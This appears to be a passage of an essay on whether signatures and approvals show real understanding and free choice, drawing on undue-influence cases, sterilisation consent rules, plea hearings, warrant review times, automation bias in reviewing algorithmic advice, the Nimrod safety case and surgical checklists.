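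One reply is that valid consent never required anyone to understand the whole document. The bus driver needs to know that she is joining an experiment, that she may get a placebo, that the new drug could cause serious bleeding, and that she can refuse. The rest of the form can be there for reference. *Why ‘understanding’ of research may not be necessary for ethical emergency research* takes this argument furthest, for research during obstetric emergencies, when a woman may have no time to absorb even a short list. Outside emergencies the reply is attractive, because four facts are few enough to teach and to check. But it does not show that most existing signatures represent valid consent, because randomisation and placebo belong on any short list for a trial like hers, and participants in the pooled studies understood these two items least.

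In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), the philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill instead treat consent as a waiver. Normally, surgeons may not cut people open and researchers may not experiment on them. A person who consents sets aside one of these prohibitions for one purpose and leaves the others in force. She therefore needs to understand what she is permitting, but not everything a researcher could tell her about it. This explains why some failures of understanding in the comprehension studies matter less than others. If the bus driver forgets the paragraph on confidentiality, she loses little, because she has not waived her right to it and the hospital must still keep her records private.

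The waiver theory treats consent as giving up a claim. Normally a patient can expect her doctor to choose the treatment he thinks best for her. In a randomised trial, she gives that up and lets a computer assign her treatment. If she believes her doctor is still choosing, it is hard to see how she has waived her claim to his judgement. About half of the participants in the pooled studies did not understand randomisation.

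The theory also applies only to personal consent. An engineer who certifies a bridge is not waiving her own claim, and she cannot waive the drivers' claims for them. So if she did not understand the certificate, she cannot defend it by saying that she knew in general terms what she was permitting.

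## Voluntariness, independent advice and waiting periods

A wife who guarantees her husband's business loan may understand every clause, including exactly what she would owe and that she could lose her home. But she may be signing because he has told her he will leave if she refuses. She would pass any test of comprehension, but her signature would not show that she agreed freely.

English courts can set aside an agreement that someone obtained by "undue influence". This includes threats and other open pressure, as well as quieter abuses, such as when a wife trusts her husband with the family's money and he puts his own interests first. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001), the House of Lords recognised that legal advice does not rule out undue influence, because a person may understand a transaction fully and "still be acting under the undue influence of another".

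### When a wife guarantees her husband's debts

*Etridge* combined eight appeals. In seven, a wife had offered her share of the family home as security for the debts of her husband or his company, and a bank wanted to take possession. Each of these wives said her husband had unduly influenced her. In the eighth, a wife sued the solicitor who had advised her. The alleged pressure came from the husbands, but the banks held the security, and a bank cannot normally know what a couple said to each other at home.

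Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading opinion, wanted to protect wives without making banks unwilling to lend against jointly owned homes, which many small businesses rely on to raise money. He set a low threshold, under which a bank is "put on inquiry" whenever a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts. The same applies to a husband who guarantees his wife's debts, and to unmarried couples if the bank knows about the relationship. A joint loan does not normally put the bank on inquiry.

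Lord Nicholls admitted that "put on inquiry" is a misnomer, because the bank does not have to investigate whether the husband has bullied his wife. It has to take steps to make such bullying less likely. If it skips them and she proves undue influence, she can escape the guarantee.

In an earlier case, the House of Lords had suggested that someone from the bank should meet the wife privately, tell her how much she could owe, warn her of the risk and urge her to take independent advice. The banks did not adopt this. They feared that customers would later claim that a manager had made promises at the meeting, such as that the bank would keep supporting the business. They preferred to ask a solicitor to confirm in writing that he had explained the documents. Lord Nicholls accepted this alternative but specified what it should involve:

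1. The bank writes directly to the wife. It tells her that it wants a solicitor's confirmation so that she cannot later dispute that the guarantee binds her, and it asks her to choose the solicitor.
2. The bank sends the solicitor the financial details, including what the husband already owes and the purpose and terms of the new loan. If he will not let the bank share them, the loan cannot go ahead.
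3. If the bank suspects that the husband has misled his wife or is forcing her to sign, it tells the solicitor why.
4. The solicitor meets the wife face to face, without her husband. He explains in plain language that she could lose her home or become bankrupt, how much she could owe, and that the bank might later increase the loan without asking her. He also tells her that the decision is hers alone.
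5. The solicitor asks whether she wants to proceed, or would rather he negotiated, perhaps for a lower limit on her liability. If she agrees, he sends the bank his written confirmation.

In the second step, the wife learns how far in debt her husband already is, which a bare guarantee leaves out. The Law Society's guidance for solicitors, *Undue influence*, adds that the solicitor must have the expertise to interpret the figures. The fourth step may be her first chance to discuss the guarantee with somebody who is not hoping she will sign it.

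However, the solicitor advising the wife may also be acting for her husband. Lord Nicholls thought a separate solicitor would cost too much to justify requiring one, and that a family solicitor might know the couple better. He relied on the solicitor's professional duty to consider only the wife's interests when advising her. This duty addresses the solicitor's loyalty better than the wife's fear. A wife who thinks her words might get back to her husband will probably say little, however scrupulous the solicitor is.

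### Whom the certificate protects

The solicitor must tell the wife at the outset that the bank may one day use his involvement against her. If she claims that her husband overbore her will, the bank will produce the solicitor's letter in its defence. If the advice was poor, the wife normally remains bound by the guarantee and has to sue the solicitor for damages. The bank loses its protection only if it knew, or should have realised from what it knew, that she had not received proper advice.

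One of the barristers argued that, in fairness, any failure in the solicitor's advice should count against the bank, particularly if the solicitor's letter is untrue, because the bank asks for the advice for its own benefit. Lord Nicholls disagreed because the bank does not control, and is not supposed to know, what the solicitor tells the wife. A bank acting in good faith can therefore rely on a letter that confirms advice the solicitor never gave.

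The wives' lawyers called the whole system a charade. Lord Nicholls did not go that far, but he called the quality of the legal advice "the most disturbing feature of some of the present appeals". He set out the minimum content of the advice partly because some solicitors seemed not to know what the job involved. Of the seven wives in disputes with banks, four won their appeals and three, including Mrs Etridge, lost.

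The Court of Appeal had wanted a solicitor to satisfy himself that the wife was free from improper influence, and to refuse to act if he was not satisfied. The House of Lords rejected this for routine loans as "intrusive, inconclusive and expensive". Many wives would resent the questions, solicitors would seldom have the means to check the answers, and the husband would have to pay for the extra work. The judges also thought that an adult may make a foolish decision for reasons of her own. A solicitor should refuse to continue only in exceptional cases, where it is glaringly obvious that someone is grievously wronging his client.

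Lord Nicholls acknowledged that some husbands would still mislead or coerce their wives, and that only a ban on such guarantees could prevent it. Lord Bingham expected the procedure to eliminate, or virtually eliminate, the risk that a husband had misled his wife about the facts, but to reduce the risk of coercion only to a level at which it was proper for the bank to lend. His claim about misleading seems optimistic given the trials of medical consent, in which an extra talk with a doctor barely raised patients' scores. His claim about coercion is more cautious but no easier to check, since nobody knew how many wives were coerced, though Lord Nicholls presumed that they were a small minority.

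Meeting a solicitor may persuade some frightened wives not to sign, which makes the meeting worthwhile. But the solicitor's letter afterwards is poor evidence that a particular wife signed freely, because a solicitor who does not have to look for coercion will send much the same letter whether or not she was coerced.

Whether the bank must follow the procedure also depends on what it knows. Catherine Waller-Edwards owned a home without a mortgage and had substantial savings when she met Mr Bishop, who persuaded her to exchange them for a property he was building. In 2013 he remortgaged it for £384,000. The bank understood that most of the money would buy a second property for the couple to let, but £39,500 was to pay off his car loan and credit card. A judge later found that Mr Bishop had unduly influenced her. Three courts nevertheless held that the bank had not needed to take the *Etridge*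 steps, because this was a joint loan.

The UK Supreme Court reversed the lower courts in *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025). A bank must now follow the procedure whenever more than a trivial part of a joint loan will pay one borrower's own debts. *Economic abuse, the bank, and the devil in the detail* (Rowan, 2025) had criticised the Court of Appeal for missing a chance to reconsider banks' responsibilities towards victims of economic abuse. The new test is clear and cheap for banks to apply, but it still leaves out people whose partners coerce them into a loan that looks entirely joint. Ms Waller-Edwards came within the rule because about 10% of the loan was meant to pay off Mr Bishop's car loan and credit card, though he in fact spent the money on a divorce payment and an existing mortgage. If he had not told the bank about the car loan and credit card, the rule would not have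 protected her, even though she would have been under the same pressure.

### A bride who signed against advice

In the High Court of Australia case *Thorne v Kennedy* (2017), Ms Thorne, as the court called her, received much better advice than the advice that troubled Lord Nicholls. She was a 36-year-old Eastern European woman with no substantial assets who moved to Australia to marry Mr Kennedy, a 67-year-old property developer worth A$18 million to A$24 million. Soon after they met online, he had told her that she would have to "sign paper" because his money was for his children.

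Ten days before the wedding in September 2007, Mr Kennedy drove his fiancée to an independent solicitor and waited in the car. She learned there that the agreement he wanted her to sign would give her nothing if they separated within three years, and A$50,000 if they separated later without children. By then her parents and sister had flown in, and her dress was ready. Mr Kennedy had said there would be no wedding unless she signed.

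The solicitor, a specialist in family law, gave Ms Thorne written advice, then explained it in person and told her not to sign the agreement. Ms Thorne understood her to mean that it was the worst agreement the solicitor had ever seen. Ms Thorne signed it four days before the wedding. In November she signed a second, almost identical agreement, again against the solicitor's advice. The couple separated in 2011.

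Australian law required such an agreement to contain a statement that each party had received independent legal advice. That statement was true in this case, and nobody disputed that the advice was accurate, but all seven judges set both agreements aside.

Five of the judges found undue influence. They accepted the trial judge's view that Ms Thorne believed she had no choice. She depended on Mr Kennedy for everything, wanted a child, and had no permanent right to stay in Australia. Without him she would have had, in the trial judge's words, "no job, no visa, no home, no place, no community".

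Justice Gordon disagreed about undue influence. She thought Ms Thorne had understood that she could either sign or lose the relationship, and had chosen to sign. Ms Thorne was right that she had no third option, so that belief could hardly show that her judgment had failed. Justice Gordon instead set the agreements aside for unconscionable conduct, because Mr Kennedy had exploited a weakness that he had largely created. The five judges also accepted this ground.

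Justice Gordon's account of Ms Thorne's state of mind is more convincing, because a person can reason clearly about two terrible options. The majority's approach fits better with the ordinary idea of a free choice, which depends partly on what happens to someone who refuses. On either view, the agreements were not binding, even though she understood them and had independent advice.

The advice did help Ms Thorne later, as evidence. The majority reasoned that signing terms one knows to be grossly unreasonable can itself suggest undue influence. The solicitor's letter was useful because it set out what was wrong with the agreement and recorded the solicitor's concern that Ms Thorne was signing only to save the wedding. A letter that only confirmed she had received advice would have helped Mr Kennedy more than her.

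The judges relied on her dependence and isolation as well as the terms, so their reasoning does not let everyone who ignores a lawyer escape a bad bargain. A rich investor who ignored advice and lost money would not have been dependent and isolated as she was.

It also mattered that Mr Kennedy both applied the pressure and benefited from the agreement. If Ms Thorne had instead guaranteed his debts to an English bank that knew nothing of her circumstances, and the bank had a solicitor's confirmation on file, it could probably have enforced the guarantee, although she would have been no freer to refuse. Courts applying the law of undue influence therefore decide who should bear a loss as well as whether somebody chose freely.

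### More time to decide

The first agreement was rushed, but a waiting period alone might not have been enough to give Ms Thorne a free choice. She signed the second agreement 40 days after the first, when the wedding was over and she had heard the same advice twice. The trial judge found that all the other circumstances that had left her without a choice remained. Mr Kennedy telephoned during her second meeting with the solicitor to ask how much longer she would be.

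A waiting period helps when the pressure will fade during it. Germany's two-week rule for people buying flats protects them from being hurried by a salesman, because his influence weakens once they go home. Ms Thorne lived with Mr Kennedy, so the pressure on her would have continued during any wait. Justice Nettle thought that things would probably have been different if Mr Kennedy had revealed his terms at the start of the relationship, before she gave up her life abroad. A month to consider the terms then, in 2006, would have helped her more than a year to consider them after she had moved to Australia.

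### Consent forms signed in labour

The main American experiment with waiting periods concerns sterilisation, and it followed serious abuses. In 1973 it emerged that an Alabama doctor had used federal money to sterilise two Black sisters aged 12 and 14. CWLU Herstory's *Sterilization Abuse*, an account by activists, says their mother, who could not read or write, was deceived into marking the consent forms with an "x". The government issued regulations in 1974. Judge Gesell's *Memorandum Opinion* records that five women and the National Welfare Rights Organization challenged them in court.

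At about the same time, a whistleblower leaked evidence about sterilisations at a public hospital in Los Angeles. Manian (2018), in *The Story of Madrigal v. Quilligan*, describes the lawsuit that ten women then brought, alleging that staff had systematically coerced Mexican-American patients. Staff had approached all ten for consent while they were in labour, she said in an interview for BackStory's *The Madrigal Ten*. The women mainly spoke Spanish, but staff pressed them to sign forms in English. Some testified that they were heavily medicated, and most had already refused several times.

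Staff also gave some of the women false or frightening reasons to agree. Gintis writes in *Madrigal v. Quilligan* that Dolores Madrigal agreed to sterilization after someone told her during labour that another pregnancy could kill her. Cardenas writes in *Who Makes the Decision to Sterilize Mexican Women?* that staff falsely told Consuelo Hermosillo she needed the operation to avoid death.

The women lost their case in 1978, and Infinite Women's *Consuelo Hermosillo* reports that Judge Jesse Curtis blamed miscommunication and language barriers. Even if he was right and the doctors acted honestly, the consent procedure had failed. A doctor who cannot talk to his patient has more reason to rely on her signature, but a signature on a page she cannot read does not show what she wants. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Landmark suit over sterilizations* (2006), the case still led to reform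 in California, including clearer regulations and simpler forms in patients' own languages.

### The 30-day wait

The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) sets out the rules that the federal government adopted in November 1978 for sterilisations paid for by Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The patient must be at least 21. She must sign the form at least 30 days but no more than 180 days before the operation. Staff may not take her consent while she is in labour, having or seeking an abortion, or under the influence of alcohol or other substances that affect her awareness. If she gives birth prematurely or needs emergency abdominal surgery, a 72-hour wait is enough, but for a premature birth she must also have signed at least 30 days before her due date.

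Someone must also tell the woman aloud that the operation is considered irreversible, what the alternatives are, and that she can change her mind without losing any federal benefits. The assurance about benefits also appears at the top of the form. It is a well-aimed safeguard because a woman who fears that her family will lose its welfare payments if she refuses gains more from it than from a general statement that she is acting of her own free will.

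The form needs up to four signatures: the patient's, the interpreter's if there was one, that of the person who obtained her consent, and the surgeon's. The last two signers must certify that, as far as they know, she consented knowingly and voluntarily. But the Los Angeles women were complaining about the people in those two roles. A certificate from a nurse who has spent the morning pressing a patient to agree is almost no evidence that the patient agreed freely. It does make the nurse personally responsible for a false statement, which may deter her.

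The interpreter's signature is more useful, since it addresses the problem of forms in a language the patient cannot read. The patient may also have a witness of her own choosing in the room. The form has no line for that witness to sign, even though the witness is the person least likely to share the hospital's interests.

The date on the form is harder to dispute than any of these certificates, because checking it doesn't require anyone to decide whether the woman was frightened or what the nurse said to her. If she gives birth on 20 June and the form is dated 20 June, Medicaid will not pay for the operation. This gives the hospital a financial reason to check the date before it operates, and staff would have to falsify the date to get around the rule.

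The same strictness can deny women an operation they want. A pregnancy lasts about 40 weeks, so a woman who gives birth on her due date has a valid form only if she signed it between roughly the 14th and 36th weeks. A form she signed at her first appointment in the tenth week has expired. If she signed in the 37th week, she is nine days short, and neither exception applies because the birth is neither premature nor an emergency. She will have to return for the operation later, with a newborn to look after, and she may become pregnant again first. The federal rule does not impose this wait on women whose private insurance pays for the operation.

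Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 of 1,000 women who sign sterilisation consent forms are under pressure that would fade within a month. The 30-day wait would stop all 50 unwanted operations, but it would also block 190 of the 950 women who want the operation. That may be justified, because an unwanted sterilisation is permanent and a blocked one can still take place later.

If a three-day wait would stop 45 of the 50 and block only 20 of the 950, the other 27 days would prevent five more unwanted operations but block 170 more wanted ones, or 34 for each one prevented. That would be much harder to justify. The real figures may be more favourable to the longer wait, particularly if many women are under pressure from a partner or a clinic for weeks during pregnancy. But a three-day wait would have excluded nearly every form first signed in labour, which was the abuse in Los Angeles.

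*Final Federal Sterilization Consent Recommendations* (2023) proposes changing the waiting period, lowering the minimum age to 18 and letting women consent when they are having or seeking an abortion. It would also keep the form valid for 365 days, so a woman could sign early in pregnancy and the form would still be valid at the birth. This seems to remove little protection, since she can withdraw her consent at any time. The old limits were still in force in April 2026, when Oregon last updated its guide for patients and clinics, *Sterilization Consent Guide*.

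The rule excludes some people whether or not they consent. Medicaid will not pay to sterilise anyone whom a court has declared mentally incompetent, unless a court has also found them competent to consent to sterilisation. Nor will it pay for anyone confined in a prison or a mental hospital, including patients who entered the hospital voluntarily. Lord Nicholls described this kind of ban as the only complete protection for wives. It stops Medicaid from funding any coerced operation in these groups, but also denies funding to the few people who understand the operation and want it.

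### Questions from a judge

American criminal courts question defendants who plead guilty to check that they are doing so freely. In *Boykin v. Alabama* (1969), the US Supreme Court reversed the convictions of a man who had received death sentences after pleading guilty to five robberies. The record did not show that the trial judge had asked him any questions about his pleas. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure now requires a federal judge to speak to the defendant personally in open court and check that he understands the charge, the possible penalties and the rights he is giving up. The judge must also determine that the plea did not result from force, threats or promises, "other than promises in a plea agreement".

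That exception leaves out the pressure that matters most to many defendants. Suppose a prosecutor offers a man one year in prison if he pleads guilty, and he would probably get ten years if a jury convicted him. If his chance of conviction is above 10%, he will serve less time on average by pleading guilty. An innocent man with weak evidence against him might well accept, and he could truthfully tell the judge that no one had threatened him.

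A defendant knows that a hesitant answer could cost him his plea deal. If his lawyer has told him what the judge needs to hear, he will say that he is pleading freely whether he is or not. Once nearly every defendant gives the same answers, the judge can learn no more about pressure from those answers than from a signature.

The hearing has advantages over a solicitor's letter. The judge is neutral, can refuse the plea, and must find that the facts support it, which may expose some false confessions. But the questioning takes place in public, and a man whose co-defendant has threatened his family is unlikely to report the threat with the co-defendant's friends sitting behind him. For much the same reason, Lord Nicholls insisted that the solicitor see the wife without her husband.

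Open questions would help somewhat, as they do in teach-back. If the judge asks why the defendant is pleading guilty today, the defendant may say that he has been in jail for two months and will go home if he pleads guilty. The judge would not learn this from a "yes" to the usual question.

### Matching the safeguard to the pressure

The cases suggest that each safeguard works against some kinds of pressure and not others.

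| Safeguard | Pressure it can reduce or reveal | Pressure it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Private meeting with a solicitor | A husband's presence in the room, or his false account of the debt | Threats waiting for her at home |
| Detailed written advice not to sign | Pressure to accept terms so bad that signing them needs an explanation | Pressure to accept terms that look ordinary |
| 30-day wait | Labour, sedation or a salesman's deadline | Dependence or threats that last longer than a month |
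| A judge's questions | Threats that the defendant is willing to report | Lawful plea offers, and threats he is afraid to mention |

Combining these safeguards helps only if they address different problems. Ms Thorne had a private meeting, detailed advice and more than a month to consider the second agreement, but none of these gave her a visa or somewhere else to live.

A better way to find lasting pressure is to ask the signer, in private, what will happen if she says no. A wife might answer that the bank will refuse the loan and her husband will be disappointed, or that he will throw her out. She can still lie, but she has to make up an answer instead of agreeing to one somebody else wrote. Lord Nicholls had good reason not to require such questions for every business loan. His objections about cost and intrusion are weaker when the decision is a sterilisation or a prison sentence, because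 an hour of awkward questions is a minor burden compared with an irreversible mistake.

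## Whether official approvers examine what they sign

A judge who gives official approval for the police to search a stranger's house risks very little if he is wrong, whereas a wife who guarantees her husband's debts risks her own home. Unlike most patients and guarantors, the judge is also an expert, so the main doubt about his signature is whether he examined the papers, meaning that he studied them himself and didn't just receive them. A busy official may approve without examining the papers, which is called rubber-stamping, and the signature looks the same either way.

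### Three minutes for a search warrant

American police generally need a warrant to search a home. An officer sets out the facts in a sworn statement, and a judge decides whether they show "probable cause", roughly a reasonable basis for believing that evidence of a crime is there. The resident is not told about the application and cannot oppose it, so the judge is the only outside check before the search.

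*Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analysed 33,465 warrant applications that police in Utah filed electronically between March 2017 and January 2020. Utah's system logged when the officer applied, when the judge first opened the file and when the judge decided. Other states' records may show only the first and last of these times, and the interval between them includes hours when nobody was reading the application.

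Judges took a median of three minutes and three seconds to review a warrant application, and about one in ten reviews took a minute or less. These times include everything the judge did after opening the file, such as issuing the warrant, so the reading itself was often shorter. Excluding applications that officers withdrew, judges approved about 93% on first submission and 98% eventually.

Judges took a median of 2 minutes 50 seconds to approve an application and 6 minutes 54 seconds to refuse one. In theory, refusals should be quicker, because a judge can refuse at the first fatal gap but has to check every element before approving. The researchers infer that judges expect to approve applications and that they finish quickly if everything looks normal.

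The length of an affidavit had almost no relation to how long the judge spent on it (a correlation of 0.069). After the researchers controlled for other factors, each extra 600 words added about a minute. An average adult, reading non-fiction at 238 words a minute, would need about two and a half minutes to read 600 words, so even the adjusted figure suggests skimming. The researchers conclude that judges skimmed or only partly read at least half of the warrants they approved.

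Several judges told the researchers that many applications are simple or repetitive. The most common example was a request to take blood from a suspected drunk driver, which follows a template. But excluding these from the analysis raised the median approval time by only 21 seconds. Excluding resubmissions, near-duplicates and standard wording also made little difference.

Skimming can still be sensible, since an experienced judge knows where to find the important facts, but some approvals were too fast even for that. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time search in which police could enter without knocking. Reading the affidavit's nearly 2,700 words of dense facts in that time would require a speed of about 3,500 words a minute. Another judge took 39 seconds to approve the seizure of "[a] rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector". The warrant did not name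 the phone's owner, so on its face it let the officer take any phone that fitted the description. The researchers thought the mistake was probably harmless in practice.

A careful reading would catch some flaws in a warrant application but not all. In 2020 police in Louisville, Kentucky, shot and killed Breonna Taylor in her home while carrying out a no-knock warrant. The judge had reportedly signed five such warrants in twelve minutes. Investigators later found that officers had lied under oath to get the warrant, which the judge could hardly have discovered from the application. But the affidavit also gave little or no reason for entering without knocking, which a judge could have noticed by reading it.

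### Why a high approval rate proves little

Utah's 98% approval rate is consistent with both careful review and rubber-stamping. Suppose, with invented figures, that a judge receives 1,000 applications, 20 of them flawed. If she catches 15 of the flawed ones and approves everything else, her approval rate is 98.5%. A colleague who reads nothing but refuses 15 applications at random to look independent would have the same approval rate, though on average he would catch fewer than one of the 20 flawed applications.

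The approval rate also depends on what officers submit. If they know that a judge is strict, they may gather more evidence first or drop weak cases, so she approves nearly everything she receives. Resubmissions raise the eventual rate further. In Utah, officers withdrew or judges refused about 10% of applications at first, and judges later approved about seven in ten of those on resubmission. Some of these refusals may have served their purpose by making an officer fill a gap in the application.

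De Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how many applications should have failed. They reject the idea that Utah's judges approve everything blindly, partly because the judges' approval rates differ so much. Some approved nearly 100% of applications while colleagues in the same district approved less than 80%. If these judges saw similar applications, they can't all have been applying the standard correctly. Officers said they sometimes held an application back until a more favourable judge came on duty. If those applications were weaker than average, the lenient judges were even more lenient than their approval rates suggest.

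The researchers also read 231 approved warrants chosen at random. Most seemed justified, but several had very weak grounds. In one case, police had found a stolen gun under a car seat and wanted DNA samples from two people in the car. The judge approved the warrant even though the affidavit did not connect the gun with any need for DNA. The state had not kept the text of refused applications, so the researchers could not check whether judges had wrongly refused any.

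### Approving an algorithm's advice

Experiments with computer advice avoid the missing-baseline problem because the researchers know which advice is wrong. They also resemble a common kind of official approval, in which software recommends a decision and a person must accept or reject it. The usual worry is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them.

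*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public. One group followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of cases and the other in 3.9%. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of discounting correct advice. This is some evidence against the fear that people accept whatever a computer tells them. Given these results, though, a high refusal rate is also poor evidence of careful examination, because someone who distrusts the software can reject many recommendations without studying any of them.

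The experiment tested only whether people followed wrong advice. It did not test whether they missed problems that the system failed to flag, which the safety report lists as a second form of automation bias. The second form may be more dangerous for officials, because they have nothing to question when the software raises no alarm.

Experts may be less prone to automation bias than the volunteers in many experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the task. Experts doing realistic versions of their own work showed much weaker signs of the bias or none. The survey suggests that many of the earlier participants had no incentive to review the recommendations properly.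 This is only partly reassuring about officials, because Utah's judges were experts doing their own jobs and most still had little to gain from spending ten more minutes on a file.

Judges who receive algorithmic advice sometimes override it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a trial in which some judges saw recommendations based on a pretrial risk score and followed them 70% of the time. Their rates of error about who would reoffend did not differ significantly from those of judges who never saw the score. Overriding recommendations helps only if judges override the mistaken ones. In another study in the review, some judges outperformed the algorithm. In a third, judges' departures from algorithmic sentencing advice varied with the defendant's race, which may reflect bias.

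*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers know they may override the system, train on cases where it is known to be wrong, and see its confidence and limits when they decide. Overriding should also not harm their careers where managers measure throughput. That last condition is probably the hardest to meet. If a manager expects 60 files a day, a reviewer who spends half an hour on one doubtful file has to rush the others or miss the target.

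Good tools may not ensure that approvers examine what they sign. *Confirmation bias* reports two studies in which people judged answers from an AI they knew was usually right.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that it was difficult to give reviewers meaningful help. A reviewer who has just seen 50 correct answers in a row may understandably expect the next one to be correct too.

### The Nimrod safety case

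The approval of a safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft suggests that an official with months to read one large file will not necessarily examine it better than a judge with a queue of cases. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. According to the summary in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, BAE Systems drew up the Nimrod safety case with a Ministry of Defence project team, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The Nimrod Review, an independent inquiry by Charles Haddon-Cave that reported in 2009, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It was full of errors and missed the key dangers. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture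 and priorities* quotes the Review's conclusion that the safety case had been the best opportunity to prevent the accident.

A wing commander signed off the Nimrod safety case. According to the London Review of Books' *normalisation of deviance*, the Review found that he had "failed to check carefully" first, and he was later promoted. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the criticisms of the ministry's project team, which signed off BAE's work without reading its reports carefully or checking the work in any other way. The team had also put a relatively junior person in charge of the task without adequate supervision, and it did not properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case.

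A careful reader could have caught errors in the document, but would have found it harder to notice a danger it left out. The London Review of Books makes a comparison with a butcher whose meat caused an outbreak of food poisoning. His food-safety plan claimed that meat cooled at a physically impossible speed, which an inspector could have caught by checking the figures. The plan also left out how he processed bought-in products, and mistakes in handling them caused the outbreak. To notice that gap, an inspector would have had to compare the plan with what happened in the shop.

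### A merger approved in two hours

Courts are usually reluctant to second-guess company directors. Under the business judgment rule, American judges presume that directors informed themselves and acted in good faith. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) is the best-known case in which plaintiffs overcame that presumption.

Jerome Van Gorkom, the chairman and chief executive of Trans Union, called a board meeting and announced for the first time that he had found a buyer for the company. The directors approved the sale after two hours. *Due Care as a Prerequisite for Protection Under the Business Judgment Rule* explains that they relied solely on his account of the deal and its merits. *Proceduralism* (2023) adds that they had not seen the merger agreement. The court held that they had been grossly negligent and were personally liable because they had not adequately informed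 themselves, particularly about the company's value. Two of the five judges dissented.

The ruling concerned how the directors had decided, so they could have been liable even if the sale was a good idea. People who have sat on a board for years need less time than a stranger to judge an offer for the company, but they cannot know from experience what is in an agreement they have not read.

Delaware's legislature responded in 1986 by allowing companies to adopt a charter provision that protects directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. The law addressed a reasonable fear that competent people would refuse to join boards if one hurried decision could ruin them. It also removed much of the financial incentive the court had just given directors to read what they approve.

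Boards can also protect themselves by holding a longer meeting, commissioning an outside valuation and recording both in the minutes. These steps give directors more information, which makes an informed decision more likely. But a director can attend the whole meeting without opening the valuation, and the minutes won't show that.

### When several people sign

A common response to a careless approval is to require more signatures. In a hypothetical example, an aircraft has a serious defect and each of three approvers has a 40% chance of missing it. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%.

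In practice approvers often read the same file. Suppose that in 20% of cases the file omits the defect, so nobody who relies on the file can find it. In the other 80%, each approver misses it 25% of the time. Each approver still misses 40% of defects overall (20% plus a quarter of 80%). But the chance that *n* approvers all miss the defect is now

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25ⁿ.

| Number of approvers | All miss it, if misses are independent | All miss it, if they share the file |
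|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 21% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 20% |

When signers share a file, the third signature reduces the risk by only about four percentage points, and further signatures can never bring it below 20%. Trans Union's directors were in a similar position because they all relied on what Van Gorkom told them.

Giving one approver a different source of information would be better. If two people read the file and a third inspects the aircraft without relying on it, and she also misses 40% of defects, the chance that all three miss the defect falls to 10% (25% × 40%). That is less than half the risk with three people reading the file.

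Extra signatures can make things worse if each approver checks less carefully, expecting the others to catch mistakes. Suppose an approver misses 40% of defects when working alone but 75% when two others also sign. Even if the three approvers' misses are independent, 42% of defects will get past all of them, slightly more than would get past one approver working alone. The ministry, BAE and QinetiQ may each have been somewhat reassured by the other two's involvement.

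### Surgical checklists

Surgery provides the best evidence that a required procedure can make professionals check more. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which staff confirm aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, a nurse and an anaesthetist might confirm that they have the right patient, and the surgeon tells the team how much blood loss to expect. Different people contribute what they know while the team can still stop.

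In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (2009), Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested a checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Each hospital had a local project leader and support from its management, and the researchers told the leaders where their hospitals were falling short.

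A much larger test followed in Ontario, where the health ministry required hospitals from July 2010 to report publicly how often they used a checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared more than 100,000 operations at 101 hospitals before adoption with a similar number afterwards. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. The complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

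One explanation is that staff completed the checklist without doing the checks. Almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported their own compliance as 99% or 100% in early 2013, usually through a coordinator who noted whether staff had completed the checklist. In the eight-hospital study, researchers recorded whether patients had received six safety measures. Even with the checklist, only 56.7% received all six, up from 34.2%. The two figures measure different things, but the gap casts doubt on the reports of near-perfect compliance. *Compliance and Effectiveness of WHO Surgical Safety Check list* reports that teams often complete only part of the checklist, and that resistance from individuals, particularly senior doctors, is the most common barrier. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* describes similar problems, which varied by surgical specialty.

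Poor training is another possible explanation. Urbach and colleagues note that only studies with team training or a wider safety programme had matched the original gains. But 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals had used some special intervention or educational programme, so this explanation holds only if much of that training was weak.

Ontario's hospitals may also have had less room to improve. A Chilean study, *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation*, found fewer deaths after adoption and suggests that checklists help most where standards are not yet high. Consistent with this, deaths in the eight-hospital study fell from 2.1% to 1.0% at hospitals in poorer countries, but only from 0.9% to 0.6% at those in richer ones, where the change was not statistically significant. Ontario's patients were also at lower risk, since 61% of the operations were day surgery,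 compared with about 10% in the eight-hospital study.

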